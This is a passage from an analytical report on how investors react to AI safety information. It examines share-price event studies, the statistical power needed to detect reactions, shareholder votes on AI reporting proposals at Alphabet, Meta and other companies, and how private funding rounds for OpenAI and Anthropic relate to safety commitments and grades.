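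The legal protection has limits because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had described the misuse of user data in this way. Companies often leave a warning unchanged after an incident, which may leave them less protected the next time.

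Companies that disclose AI risks may also differ from those that don't. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% at Meta. Investors may already expect accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance features because of years of news coverage, whatever its annual report contains.

Researchers could test whether investors used the warnings by examining share prices on the day each warning first appeared. The price should have fallen that day if investors used the warning, but not if the warning only offered legal protection. In the second case, the later difference should also be largest for incidents that could lead to shareholder lawsuits. This test is hard to run on annual reports because they contain a lot of other news. Until someone runs it, legal protection and differences between companies seem at least as likely to explain the result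 as investors' use of the warnings, because most of the warnings are so general.

### Cyber incidents as a comparison

Researchers have studied how share prices react to computer break-ins for more than twenty years. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues used news headlines about incidents at listed companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, the shares fell 0.89% more than expected, which would amount to $277 billion of lost market value over the period. The result was highly statistically significant by conventional methods.

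The estimated average loss of 0.89% per incident was no longer statistically significant after two corrections. The first accounted for share prices often fluctuating more than usual around an incident, which makes a margin of error based on quiet days too narrow. The second accounted for correlated price changes. Incidents tend to affect similar companies, and a serious one can move the whole market, so a hundred incidents provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones would. The corrections widened the margin of error but did not reduce the estimate. Shareholders may well have lost that much on average, but the data can't rule out zero.

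Data breaches did have a significant effect, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Companies in the health sector lost 5.2% on average. The researchers found no significant effect for ransomware, in which attackers block access to a company's data and demand payment. They tested many groups, including other industries, individual years and different news sources, so one or two significant results could be coincidences. The result for data breaches is more convincing because Campbell and others reported a similar pattern in 2003, with large losses when intruders reached confidential data and no significant losses otherwise. Another study that Maréchal and colleagues cite found a smaller loss of 0.37% from data breaches. Their own paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

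The low cost of a typical incident helps explain why the average share-price reaction is weak. Romanosky examined more than 12,000 cyber events and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of $170,000. Most listed companies can absorb a cost of that size without a visible change in their share price. Data breaches may be different because customers whose information was stolen can complain, claim compensation or leave.

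AI incidents might follow the same pattern, with investors reacting mainly when the people harmed can impose costs on the company. This would also fit the evidence from annual reports, which mention system failures more often than harm to society. If so, share prices are least likely to react to news of a dangerous model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### Gains around model releases

Investors react to AI news that affects companies' prospects. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They estimated how closely each company's share price followed this growth between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the shares most exposed to AI use returned 1.7% more than the least exposed.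 Other developers' releases had a weaker effect.

Adjusting for ordinary factors reduced the difference around frontier releases to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. In weeks without frontier releases, the difference was still positive, at about 0.34% a week. Investors apparently learn about AI's progress gradually as well as on release days, so a study of only a few dates would miss part of their response.

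Investors may still have considered the system cards, since shares can rise even if a model's dangers reduce the gain. Retail was the most exposed industry, so the most exposed companies were not necessarily AI developers. Retailers may benefit from using the models without being liable for how developers test them.

In *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos Martins identified shocks that affected AI shares but not the rest of the market, then looked for the news behind them. The shocks coincided with acquisitions, new products, new versions, and regulations and policies on AI. Campos Martins does not list incidents or safety reports among these events. This suggests that safety news has not caused the largest movements, but the method isn't designed to find small ones. The inclusion of regulation is consistent with Shen's tentative evidence that investors care about AI policy.

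### Safety announcements in 2026

An unlisted developer's announcement can affect the shares of other companies. In early February 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool for legal tasks such as reviewing documents and checking compliance. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal publications and software, then fell. Johannesson and colleagues consider the fall consistent with investors expecting stronger competition. Shares in data and software companies were already falling, so the announcement may not have caused the whole decline.

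Researchers could also look for share-price reactions to safety news, but these would be harder to interpret. Hitachi Research Institute's *AI's Impact on Risk Management* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable AI system, and withheld it from general release. An investor who believed the model was dangerous might buy shares in cybersecurity companies, expecting their customers to need more protection. Another might sell the same shares because such a model could replace the companies' products. So even a large rise or fall in those shares would not show how seriously investors took the danger.

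The choice of benchmark also affects the measured reaction. Event studies often compare a share with an index of its industry, and Johannesson and colleagues warn that AI news can move the index itself. When Intel disclosed a long manufacturing delay in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted an index that included it, making Intel's loss look larger than it was.

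A warning about the whole industry can have the opposite effect. Suppose it lowers the price of every AI company by 2%, and a study compares one of them with an index made up of the others:

abnormal return = −2% − (0 + 1 × −2%) = 0

The study would find no reaction even though investors had marked down the entire industry. Comparing the company with the broad market would show most of the fall. If AI companies make up a quarter of the market and fall by 2% while other shares stay flat, the market falls by 0.5% and the abnormal return is −1.5%. But a broad index removes less of the effect of unrelated news about technology companies. Johannesson and colleagues suggest comparing results from different indices, leaving out affected competitors and examining intraday prices.

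This problem would affect any study of how share prices reacted to the essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on Saturday, 12 September 2026. The essay called on the industry to pace the development of frontier models. Investors could not trade US shares on it until Monday, after two days of other news.

OpenAI's announcements later that month came too close together to study separately. By Friday 25 September, the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models. On Monday 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was shelving a planned model release. A window of three trading days centred on the Friday would capture both pieces of news. Borri and colleagues' data end in April, too early to cover either.

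Because OpenAI was not listed, a researcher would have to look at the share prices of companies that own part of it or do business with it. Suppose a stake in a developer makes up 5% of a listed company's value, and a safety announcement lowers the developer's value by 10%. The listed company should lose 0.5% of its value, which is well within an ordinary day's movement. A pause might lower the developer's expected revenue while reducing its risk of a costly accident, and these effects could cancel out.

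### How many events a study would need

A safety report may have too small an effect on the share price for a researcher to detect, even if investors read it carefully. Suppose a report persuades them that an event costing 15% of a company's value is 2 percentage points more likely than they had thought:

expected price change = 0.02 × −15% = −0.3%

A 0.3% fall in the shares of a $2 trillion company is a loss of $6 billion. But if the share's abnormal return has a daily standard deviation of about 2%, a one-day fall of that size is indistinguishable from noise.

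Averaging over many reports reduces the noise. The number needed is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ δ)²

where n is the number of independent events, σ is the daily noise and δ is the size of the true average reaction. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real reaction. In this example, n is (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.3)², or about 350. A study of a single report would have only about a 5% chance of finding a significant reaction, which is barely more than the chance of a false alarm. With 30 reports, the chance rises to about 13%.

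Larger reactions need far fewer events. The next table applies the same formula to the losses that Maréchal and colleagues estimated for cyber incidents.

| Average loss | Example | Independent events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Invented safety report | 350 |
| 0.89% | All cyber incidents | 40 |
| 1.3% | Data breaches | 19 |
| 5.2% | Cyber incidents in the health sector | 2 |

These numbers hold only if the researcher knows the exact day of the news. If the news could have reached investors on any of three days, the noise over the whole period is about 3.5%, and detecting a reaction of 0.3% takes about 1,050 events. If the day is known but investors already knew half of what a report contained, the reaction would be half as large, and detecting it would take four times as many events, or about 1,400. For less volatile shares with daily noise of 1%, about 90 events would be enough.

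The events must also be independent, and AI news often affects many companies at once. If the average correlation between the abnormal returns is ρ, then

effective number of events = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.01 between events, 350 events provide as much information as 78 independent ones. Adding more events can never raise the effective number above 100, so the study's chance of detecting a 0.3% reaction would stay below about one in three, well short of 80%.

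There are also too few reports. Even if all twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored had been listed, each would have needed to publish about 29 reports containing unexpected news to reach 350. Incidents are more promising to study because there are more of them and some are costly. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest linking their records to share returns, which could show whether the incidents missing from companies' filings cost shareholders money.

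Investors may have read a safety report even if a study finds no share-price reaction to it. They may have changed their valuations only slightly, already known its contents, or disagreed about whether it was good or bad news. But the result does rule out a very large reaction. With daily noise of 2%, a single day without abnormal movement makes an average loss of more than about 4% unlikely. An investor who claimed that a system card had revealed a danger worth a tenth of the company's value would have to explain why the price didn't move.

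Growing concern about a rare disaster may be easier to detect in option prices than in share prices. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 and a put option to sell it at $90 costs 50 cents. If the event in the example happens, the share falls to $85 and the option is worth $5. If the event becomes 2 percentage points more likely, the option's value rises by 10 cents, or 20%, while the share falls by only 0.3%. Option prices fluctuate more than share prices, so this advantage would be smaller in practice.

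Limited evidence links option prices to companies' AI disclosures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) reports that companies disclosing more about AI had more volatile shares, and that their options implied larger future price swings. But these companies also grew faster and invested more, and the disclosures concerned their use of AI in general. To find out whether safety information affects option prices, researchers would need to compare prices just before and after a developer publishes it, preferably on a day without a model release.

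## Shareholder votes on AI risk reporting

In a shareholder vote, investors answer one question at a time and the company publishes the result, whereas a share price combines their views of everything the company does. Since 2024, shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have voted on proposals for more reporting on AI's risks and side effects. Investors lose almost nothing by voting, so a vote is weaker evidence of concern than selling shares at a loss. A vote for a report also shows only that an investor wants the information, not that it would change what they buy.

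### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a US company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists the items on the ballot and lets them vote without attending. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held enough shares for long enough can add a proposal to it. Because US state law puts directors in charge of the company, most proposals are advisory requests for a report or a policy, and the board can refuse them even if a majority votes in favour. But directors who refuse risk losing shareholders' votes at the next election.

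A company may exclude a shareholder proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business decisions or a very small part of the company. According to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), companies used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they would not take enforcement action over an exclusion. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that had favoured shareholders, and in November they effectively stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. Companies still had to notify the SEC, but they decided largely for themselves what they could exclude.

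Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. In the year to June 2026, 334 proposals reached a vote, 47% fewer than two years earlier (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026, *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*).

The SEC's absence can make it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals from a vote, as Amazon's ballot shows. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal for the first time since 2023. The investor group Tulipshare had submitted a proposal asking how AI and data centres might affect Apple's energy strategy, but withdrew it after Apple argued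 that it amounted to micromanagement.

Shareholders' right to submit proposals may shrink further. By September 2026, the SEC was moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). Microsoft agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights until the end of 2027 anyway.

### Who casts the votes

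Fund managers vote the shares in their funds, usually under a written policy. A large manager may hold shares in thousands of companies, so many managers pay a proxy adviser, such as ISS or Glass Lewis, to research each item and recommend a vote. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that results in 2026 differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. Some investors follow the advice, but ISS may also recommend proposals that investors would have supported anyway.

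Small procedural rules favour the board. Alphabet, for example, counts a proxy with no instructions on a shareholder proposal as a vote against it.

### Correcting for founder control

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Glass Lewis puts their voting power at 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than 20% of either company's economic value. They can defeat any proposal, and their votes also hide how other shareholders voted. If all insiders oppose a proposal, then

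support among outside holders = overall support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of the votes cast)

Suppose everyone votes, and insiders hold 61% of the votes and cast them all against a proposal. Overall support of 10% then means about 26% support among outside holders (10 ÷ 0.39).

Some outside holders don't vote. If outside holders cast only 70% of their votes, the insiders' share of the votes cast rises from 61% to 69%, and the same 10% support overall means about 32% support among the outside holders who voted. The figures were similar for a 2026 proposal on AI data at Meta, which won 10.2% of the vote. *Meta AGM Results* calculates this as 32.9% when founder Mark Zuckerberg's votes are excluded.

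These figures are estimates, because neither company publishes its voting results by share class. They are too high if any of the excluded shares voted in favour, but the error is probably small, since the founders sit on the boards and both boards opposed every shareholder proposal.

Even after correcting for founder control, none of the 2026 AI proposals at Alphabet or Meta had the support of most outside shareholders. By contrast, an estimated 96% of outside votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta backed a proposal to give every share one vote. Founder control therefore can't be the only reason the AI proposals failed.

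### What the proposals asked for

The next table lists AI-related proposals at the five companies, starting with those on misinformation and misuse. The estimates for outside holders at Alphabet in 2026 come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which excludes all the ten-vote shares. A dash means no founder controls the company or there is no comparable estimate.

| Subject of the request | Company and year | Support, all votes | Support, outside holders (estimate) |
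|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on AI misinformation | Alphabet 2024 | 17.6% | 45.7% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | Alphabet 2026 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Microsoft 2025 | over 26% | – |
| The company's use of AI | Apple 2024 | over 36% | – |
| AI duties for the board's audit committee | Alphabet 2026 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Improper use of data in AI | Alphabet 2025 | 12.4% | – |
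| Improper use of data in AI | Alphabet 2026 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Improper use of data in AI | Meta 2025 | 9.9% | – |
| Improper use of data in AI | Meta 2026 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Use of chatbot conversations for advertising | Meta 2026 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Amazon 2025 | 20.1% | – |
| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Amazon 2026 | 18.4% | – |
| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Alphabet 2026 | 7.3% | 22.6% |
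| Climate goals and AI's energy use | Meta 2026 | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Water use in AI development | Alphabet 2026 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Workers' advisory council on AI | Amazon 2026 | 0.001% | – |

None of these proposals concerned the capabilities that safety frameworks cover, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The ISS review that Mishra presents in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists misinformation and weapons development among its topics, but not loss of control over AI systems. The votes are therefore evidence about AI reporting in general. Nobody knows how shareholders would vote on a request for a stricter safety framework or a more complete system card.

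One likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish some of the most detailed safety disclosures, had no public shareholders at the time. A company could also easily describe a detailed request about model testing as micromanagement.

The Microsoft proposal comes closest to addressing dangerous uses. It asked Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers, including armed forces, who use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the 60 investors who filed it in 2025 held about $80 million of Microsoft shares, so almost all of the 26% support came from other investors. Shareholders are due to vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026, and *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that the board opposes it.

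### Support for misinformation reports

The best result for a proposal about harm from AI models came in 2024. Open MIC, which organises shareholder campaigns on technology, and its co-filers asked Alphabet and Meta to report each year on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and on how well the companies were reducing them. *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (Open MIC, 2024) reports that the proposal won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. Open MIC campaigned for the proposals, so it had reason to present the results favourably.

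At Alphabet, overall support fell from 17.6% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2026. Open MIC's *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* puts independent support in 2026 at 28.9%, slightly above the table's estimate because it leaves out abstentions. Independent support may have fallen by more than the two independent figures indicate. Dividing overall support by independent support shows that Open MIC attributed about 61% of the votes to insiders in 2024 and about 68% in 2026. If the insider share were 68% in both years, independent support in 2024 would be about 55%.

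The second proposal, however, was more demanding. The first asked Alphabet to report on its risks, while the second asked the board to hire an outsider to assess what more the company could do. Alphabet had also published more about its AI testing by 2026, so some investors may have felt less need for another report.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Among proposals resubmitted in 2026 with the same request, support for the data proposal was almost unchanged at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta, while support for the energy proposal at Amazon fell by less than two points. Much of the 2026 fall in the average must therefore come from changes in which proposals were on the ballot, including new ones that received very little support.

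Average support for AI proposals also fell across all US companies, from 22.6% in 2024 to 14.7% in 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Proxy Season Highlights*, 2025). Support for shareholder proposals of every kind rose to 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). That figure is a poor guide to support for AI proposals, because about half of all proposals submitted that year concerned corporate governance, which attracts the most support.

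Outside shareholders at Alphabet gave more support to the data proposal (37.6%) than to the misinformation proposal (28.6%). Investors concerned about the cost to Alphabet had more reason to ask about data, because a company that trains AI on other people's work may have to pay for it. But the proposals also had different sponsors. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the one on data, and some investors may have based their votes partly on who filed it.

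### Existing disclosure as a reason to vote no

Alphabet's board cited the company's safety disclosures as a reason to reject requests for more. In the *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board responded to the misinformation proposal by citing Alphabet's model cards (Google's name for system cards), its yearly progress report on responsible AI and its work with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. The board also reported that one Alphabet team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make the company's AI systems misbehave. It concluded that a third-party assessment was unnecessary.

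Alphabet's reply answers part of the request by showing that the company tests its models and publishes some results. However, the filers had asked for an independent assessment of whether those measures were enough, which a company's own description of its tests cannot provide.

The board gave a similar answer to the proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. It argued that the full board already oversees AI and that, given existing disclosures, the proposal "would not provide incremental benefit to our shareholders". Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all opposed the climate and energy proposals, saying they already publish relevant information.

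Investors who oppose a proposal rarely explain why in public. Anima, an Italian fund manager, did explain its 2025 vote against a request for Alphabet to report on discrimination by generative AI. According to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google*, Anima's reason was that the data proposal on the same ballot would deal with the concern "without placing a duplicative effort on the company". Anima was choosing between two requests for information, so its vote against one isn't evidence that it didn't care about the subject.

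The proxy adviser Glass Lewis thinks investors are "reluctant to override the board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem" and a sensible solution. It adds that the audit committee proposal may have lost support because of concern that such committees already have too much to do. Minerva Analytics' *Disney Defeat* (2026), which covers shareholder proposals in general, reports that investors reject those they consider "overly prescriptive or without economic merit". These explanations are interpretations of vote totals, and investors may have had other reasons.

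The explanation that prescriptive requests win fewer votes fits the results fairly well. The two proposals to change who oversees AI, at Alphabet and Amazon, won much less support than most proposals asking for a report. But Alphabet's water proposal asked only for a report and won 1.5%, so a modest request is not enough to attract votes.

### Published expectations and recorded votes

Many institutional investors have published what they expect of companies that develop or use AI, including on board accountability, transparency and risk management. Mishra reports that members of a coalition on ethical AI represented more than $8.5 trillion in assets by February 2024. In Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, the head of responsible investment at Scottish Widows, a UK pension provider, calls AI "a major governance challenge".

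Statements like these do not commit an investor to any particular vote. An investor who wants better oversight of AI can still vote against a proposal if they think it is badly written or requests something the company already does. A fairer test is whether investors vote for proposals that match their own published expectations.

PRI, the organisation behind the UN Principles for Responsible Investment, lists three fund managers that announced in advance that they would vote for the 2026 misinformation proposal at Alphabet: Comgest, Kutxabank Gestión and Anima. Anima said an independent assessment would help shareholders judge whether Alphabet's measures work, and its planned vote is consistent with that view. But investors that announce their votes in advance are probably more committed than most. Votes submitted through the UK wealth manager Brewin Dolphin, on a ballot whose items match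 Alphabet's, were all against the proposals on misinformation, data and AI oversight.

The vote totals rule out some possibilities for how the largest investors voted. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, had 2.5% of the voting power, or about 355 million votes. The water proposal received only 185 million votes in favour, so BlackRock cannot have cast all its votes for it. The audit committee proposal received 461 million, about three quarters of which would have come from BlackRock if it supported the proposal. The misinformation proposal received 1.15 billion, so BlackRock could have voted either way. US mutual funds must file their votes with the SEC every year, and researchers could compare those records with each manager's published policy on AI.

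No AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026 won more than 38% of the votes cast by outside shareholders, although 86% of the investors in EY's survey said they had generally voted for ESG proposals. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered different investors and a much wider range of subjects.

Investors can also vote against directors whose oversight of AI they consider poor. This puts more pressure on a board, but the reason for the vote is harder to identify. At Alphabet in 2026, only an estimated 54% of outside votes supported John Hennessy, who chairs the board and its governance committee. Most outside holders opposed the company's executive pay and its unequal voting rights, and those objections could explain his result even if AI played no part.

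### Private talks with companies

Many asset managers prefer to engage with companies privately. An investor that votes against every AI proposal might still press the company to publish better safety information, and this would not show up in a vote count. Private talks can also achieve more than an advisory vote, because the investor and the company can negotiate what the company will do.

*Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that shareholders withdrew AI proposals at other Canadian companies after talking to those companies. Shopify's board called the proposal there a "solution in search of a problem", and about 27% of independent holders voted for it. If companies make concessions when support is likely to be high, the proposals that reach a vote will be the less popular ones, and average support will understate investors' influence.

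But a withdrawal does not prove that the company conceded anything. Tulipshare withdrew its proposal at Apple after the company moved to exclude it, at a time when the SEC was no longer reviewing requests to exclude proposals. Tulipshare may have won a private concession, or it may have expected to lose.

The largest investors appear to have become more cautious. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Proxy Season Review* (2025) reports that companies may have found them reluctant to express their views in 2025. That February, SEC staff issued guidance that may require an investor with more than 5% of a company to disclose more if it presses management for specific changes. Big index fund managers own more than 5% of many companies, so they have a reason to listen in meetings and ask for little.

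Even when a company changes something, outsiders can rarely tell whether investors caused it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* argues that the audit committee proposal influenced Alphabet before the vote, because the company created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it in its reply. But the filers complained in the proposal that Alphabet had rewritten its committee charters that month and removed the explicit duty to oversee human rights, so they seem to have been reacting to the reorganisation. They may have raised the subject with Alphabet earlier, but only the people involved would know.

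Companies also face pressure from sources other than investors. In June 2026, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through its AI search summaries, according to Open MIC. If Google now makes those summaries more accurate, the 28.9% shareholder vote that month may have contributed, but the court order would be a more obvious cause. Investors could make their influence easier to check by publishing dated requests before companies act. Researchers could then see whether companies that received such requests changed more than similar companies that did not.

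## Private funding of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

An investor negotiating to put $1 billion into a private company can withhold the money until it receives a safety report, whereas shareholders of a listed company usually have to ask the board, which can refuse even if they win a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic secured $217 billion in private commitments between February and May 2026, so their investors had many chances to demand safety reports.

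### What private investors can see and demand

Before they invest, private investors carry out due diligence by reading confidential accounts and contracts, questioning managers and calling customers. An investor in a frontier developer could also ask for unpublished test results, reports of near misses or the minutes of the meeting that approved a model's release. Because investors normally sign confidentiality agreements, outsiders rarely learn what they asked for or whether the answers affected the price they paid.

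The investment contract can give investors further powers. Information rights entitle them to regular accounts and budgets. A board seat lets them vote on who runs the company, while an observer seat lets them attend meetings without voting. They can also pay in stages, holding back part of the money until the company meets a condition.

In OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people). A contract could tie the same payment to an independent safety audit, but neither reported condition concerns safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later put off the listing, citing safety, and so delayed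 one of the two events that would release the $35 billion.

Investors who formally have these powers may be unable to use them. A developer that is offered more investment than it needs can choose the investors who ask for the least. At a valuation of $965 billion, $1 billion buys about 0.1% of the company, which is rarely enough for a board seat.

There seems to be no published survey of whether investors in frontier developers examine safety. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020), the best-known survey of venture capitalists, covered 885 of them at 681 firms and did not ask about AI safety. It found that 47% of firms considered the management team the most important factor in an investment. The average firm spent 118 hours on due diligence for a deal, enough time to read several system cards, but most of these firms were investing in small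 start-ups.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023, a non-profit board controlled the company that OpenAI's investors had funded. The investors had no seats on the board and could not remove its members. A commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs*, a 2024 post from a research training programme, notes that OpenAI had told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

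On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no specifics. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did, and other investors learned of it from the announcement.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Reuters reported that some were considering legal action against the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Within five days of his firing, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a mostly new board.

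The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after his return, and in February 2024 the press reported a valuation of $80 billion or more. Investors apparently did not demand a large discount for the risk that the board would do something similar.

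According to another comment on the 2024 post, Microsoft's power was informal. It could credibly threaten to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild its products, and OpenAI had to consider how future investors would judge its treatment of existing ones. Microsoft later gained an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

The investors reacted quickly and effectively, but their reaction is little evidence of how they judged OpenAI's safety. They were responding to the sudden loss of a chief executive and the likely loss of most of the staff, and the board had given them no safety information to assess. OpenAI's summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate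 information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the governance problem, and the investors pressed to reinstate him before they could have investigated that problem.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It announced one funding round twelve days before that date and another in May, so we can compare what investors paid before and after the change.

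| | 12 February 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $30 billion | $65 billion |
| Valuation, including the new money | $380 billion | $965 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | $14 billion | over $47 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 27 | about 20.5 |

The valuations come from two funding notices, Anthropic (2026) for February and Anthropic (2026) for May. Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. The May valuation was $900 billion excluding the money raised in that round, so a stake bought in February was worth about 137% more fifteen weeks later.

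Investors kept funding Anthropic after it dropped the pledge. Altimeter and Dragoneer, which had both invested in February, invested again in May, when they were among the four firms that led the round.

It is much harder to tell whether the change affected the price. Run-rate revenue more than tripled between the rounds, which could explain the whole rise in the valuation. The valuation fell relative to revenue, but that is normal for a fast-growing company because investors expect its growth to slow. If the lost pledge lowered Anthropic's value by 5%, the company would otherwise have been worth about $1,016 billion, or 21.6 times its revenue instead of 20.5. Nobody can predict that ratio precisely enough to detect the difference.

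Dropping the old pledge could have raised or lowered Anthropic's valuation. If investors thought the pledge created a 5% chance of a pause that would cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, dropping it would raise the valuation by 1%, or roughly $10 billion. Other investors may have worried that the company was now more likely to have an accident or lose safety researchers.

The comparison has other problems too. Investors in the February round may already have known about the new policy, in which case that round isn't a valid baseline. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so there is no good comparison group. And Anthropic had forfeited a contract by refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, which investors might have taken as a sign that it was still willing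 to make sacrifices for its principles.

The investors' public statements emphasise the business. GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that co-led the February round, described Anthropic as a market leader in enterprise AI and said the money would pay for research, products and infrastructure. In its May notice, Anthropic listed safety research first among the uses of the new money, three months after it dropped the pledge. Such announcements are partly marketing, so they don't reliably show what the investors and Anthropic discussed in private.

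### Safety grades and valuations

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on matters such as testing, safety frameworks and governance. The next table shows the overall grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its summer 2026 successor, alongside what investors have paid for each developer. The numerical scores run from 0 to 4.3.

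| Developer | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Valuation or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | $1.4 trillion on the stock market, December 2026 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Part of Alphabet |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Listed, but earns its money mainly from advertising |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | Listed in Hong Kong |
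| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | Part of Alibaba |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | $250 billion in its merger with SpaceX, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | Close to a $12 billion funding round, October 2026 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | €11.7 billion, September 2025 |

Four of the developers have their own valuation in the table, and their order by summer grade matches their order by value. This does not show that investors reward safety, because with only four companies even a perfect match is not statistically significant. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so chance alone would produce a perfect match about 4% of the time and an exact reversal, which would be just as striking, another 4%. The combined 8% is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

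A larger problem is that a high valuation can lead to a better grade, because a rich company can pay for more safety researchers, outside testers and published reports. The four companies also differ in revenue, so a researcher would want to account for it. But a model with both grade and revenue has to estimate three numbers (a starting level and one effect for each), so it would fit four companies almost perfectly whether or not grades affect valuations. Hartzmark and Sussman could detect investors' response to Morningstar's globes partly because about 20,000 funds received a rating.

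In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, more than twice Anthropic's $380 billion, although Anthropic had the better safety grade. By December, Anthropic was worth more. Both companies' scores moved by 0.03 or less between the two editions, so changes in their grades can't explain the reversal.

Low grades have not prevented developers from raising money. The index gave xAI a D in December 2025. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI the following February, as part of a $20 billion round. The index's next edition reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Humain may have seen private information that the panel lacked, or it may have cared more about other things.

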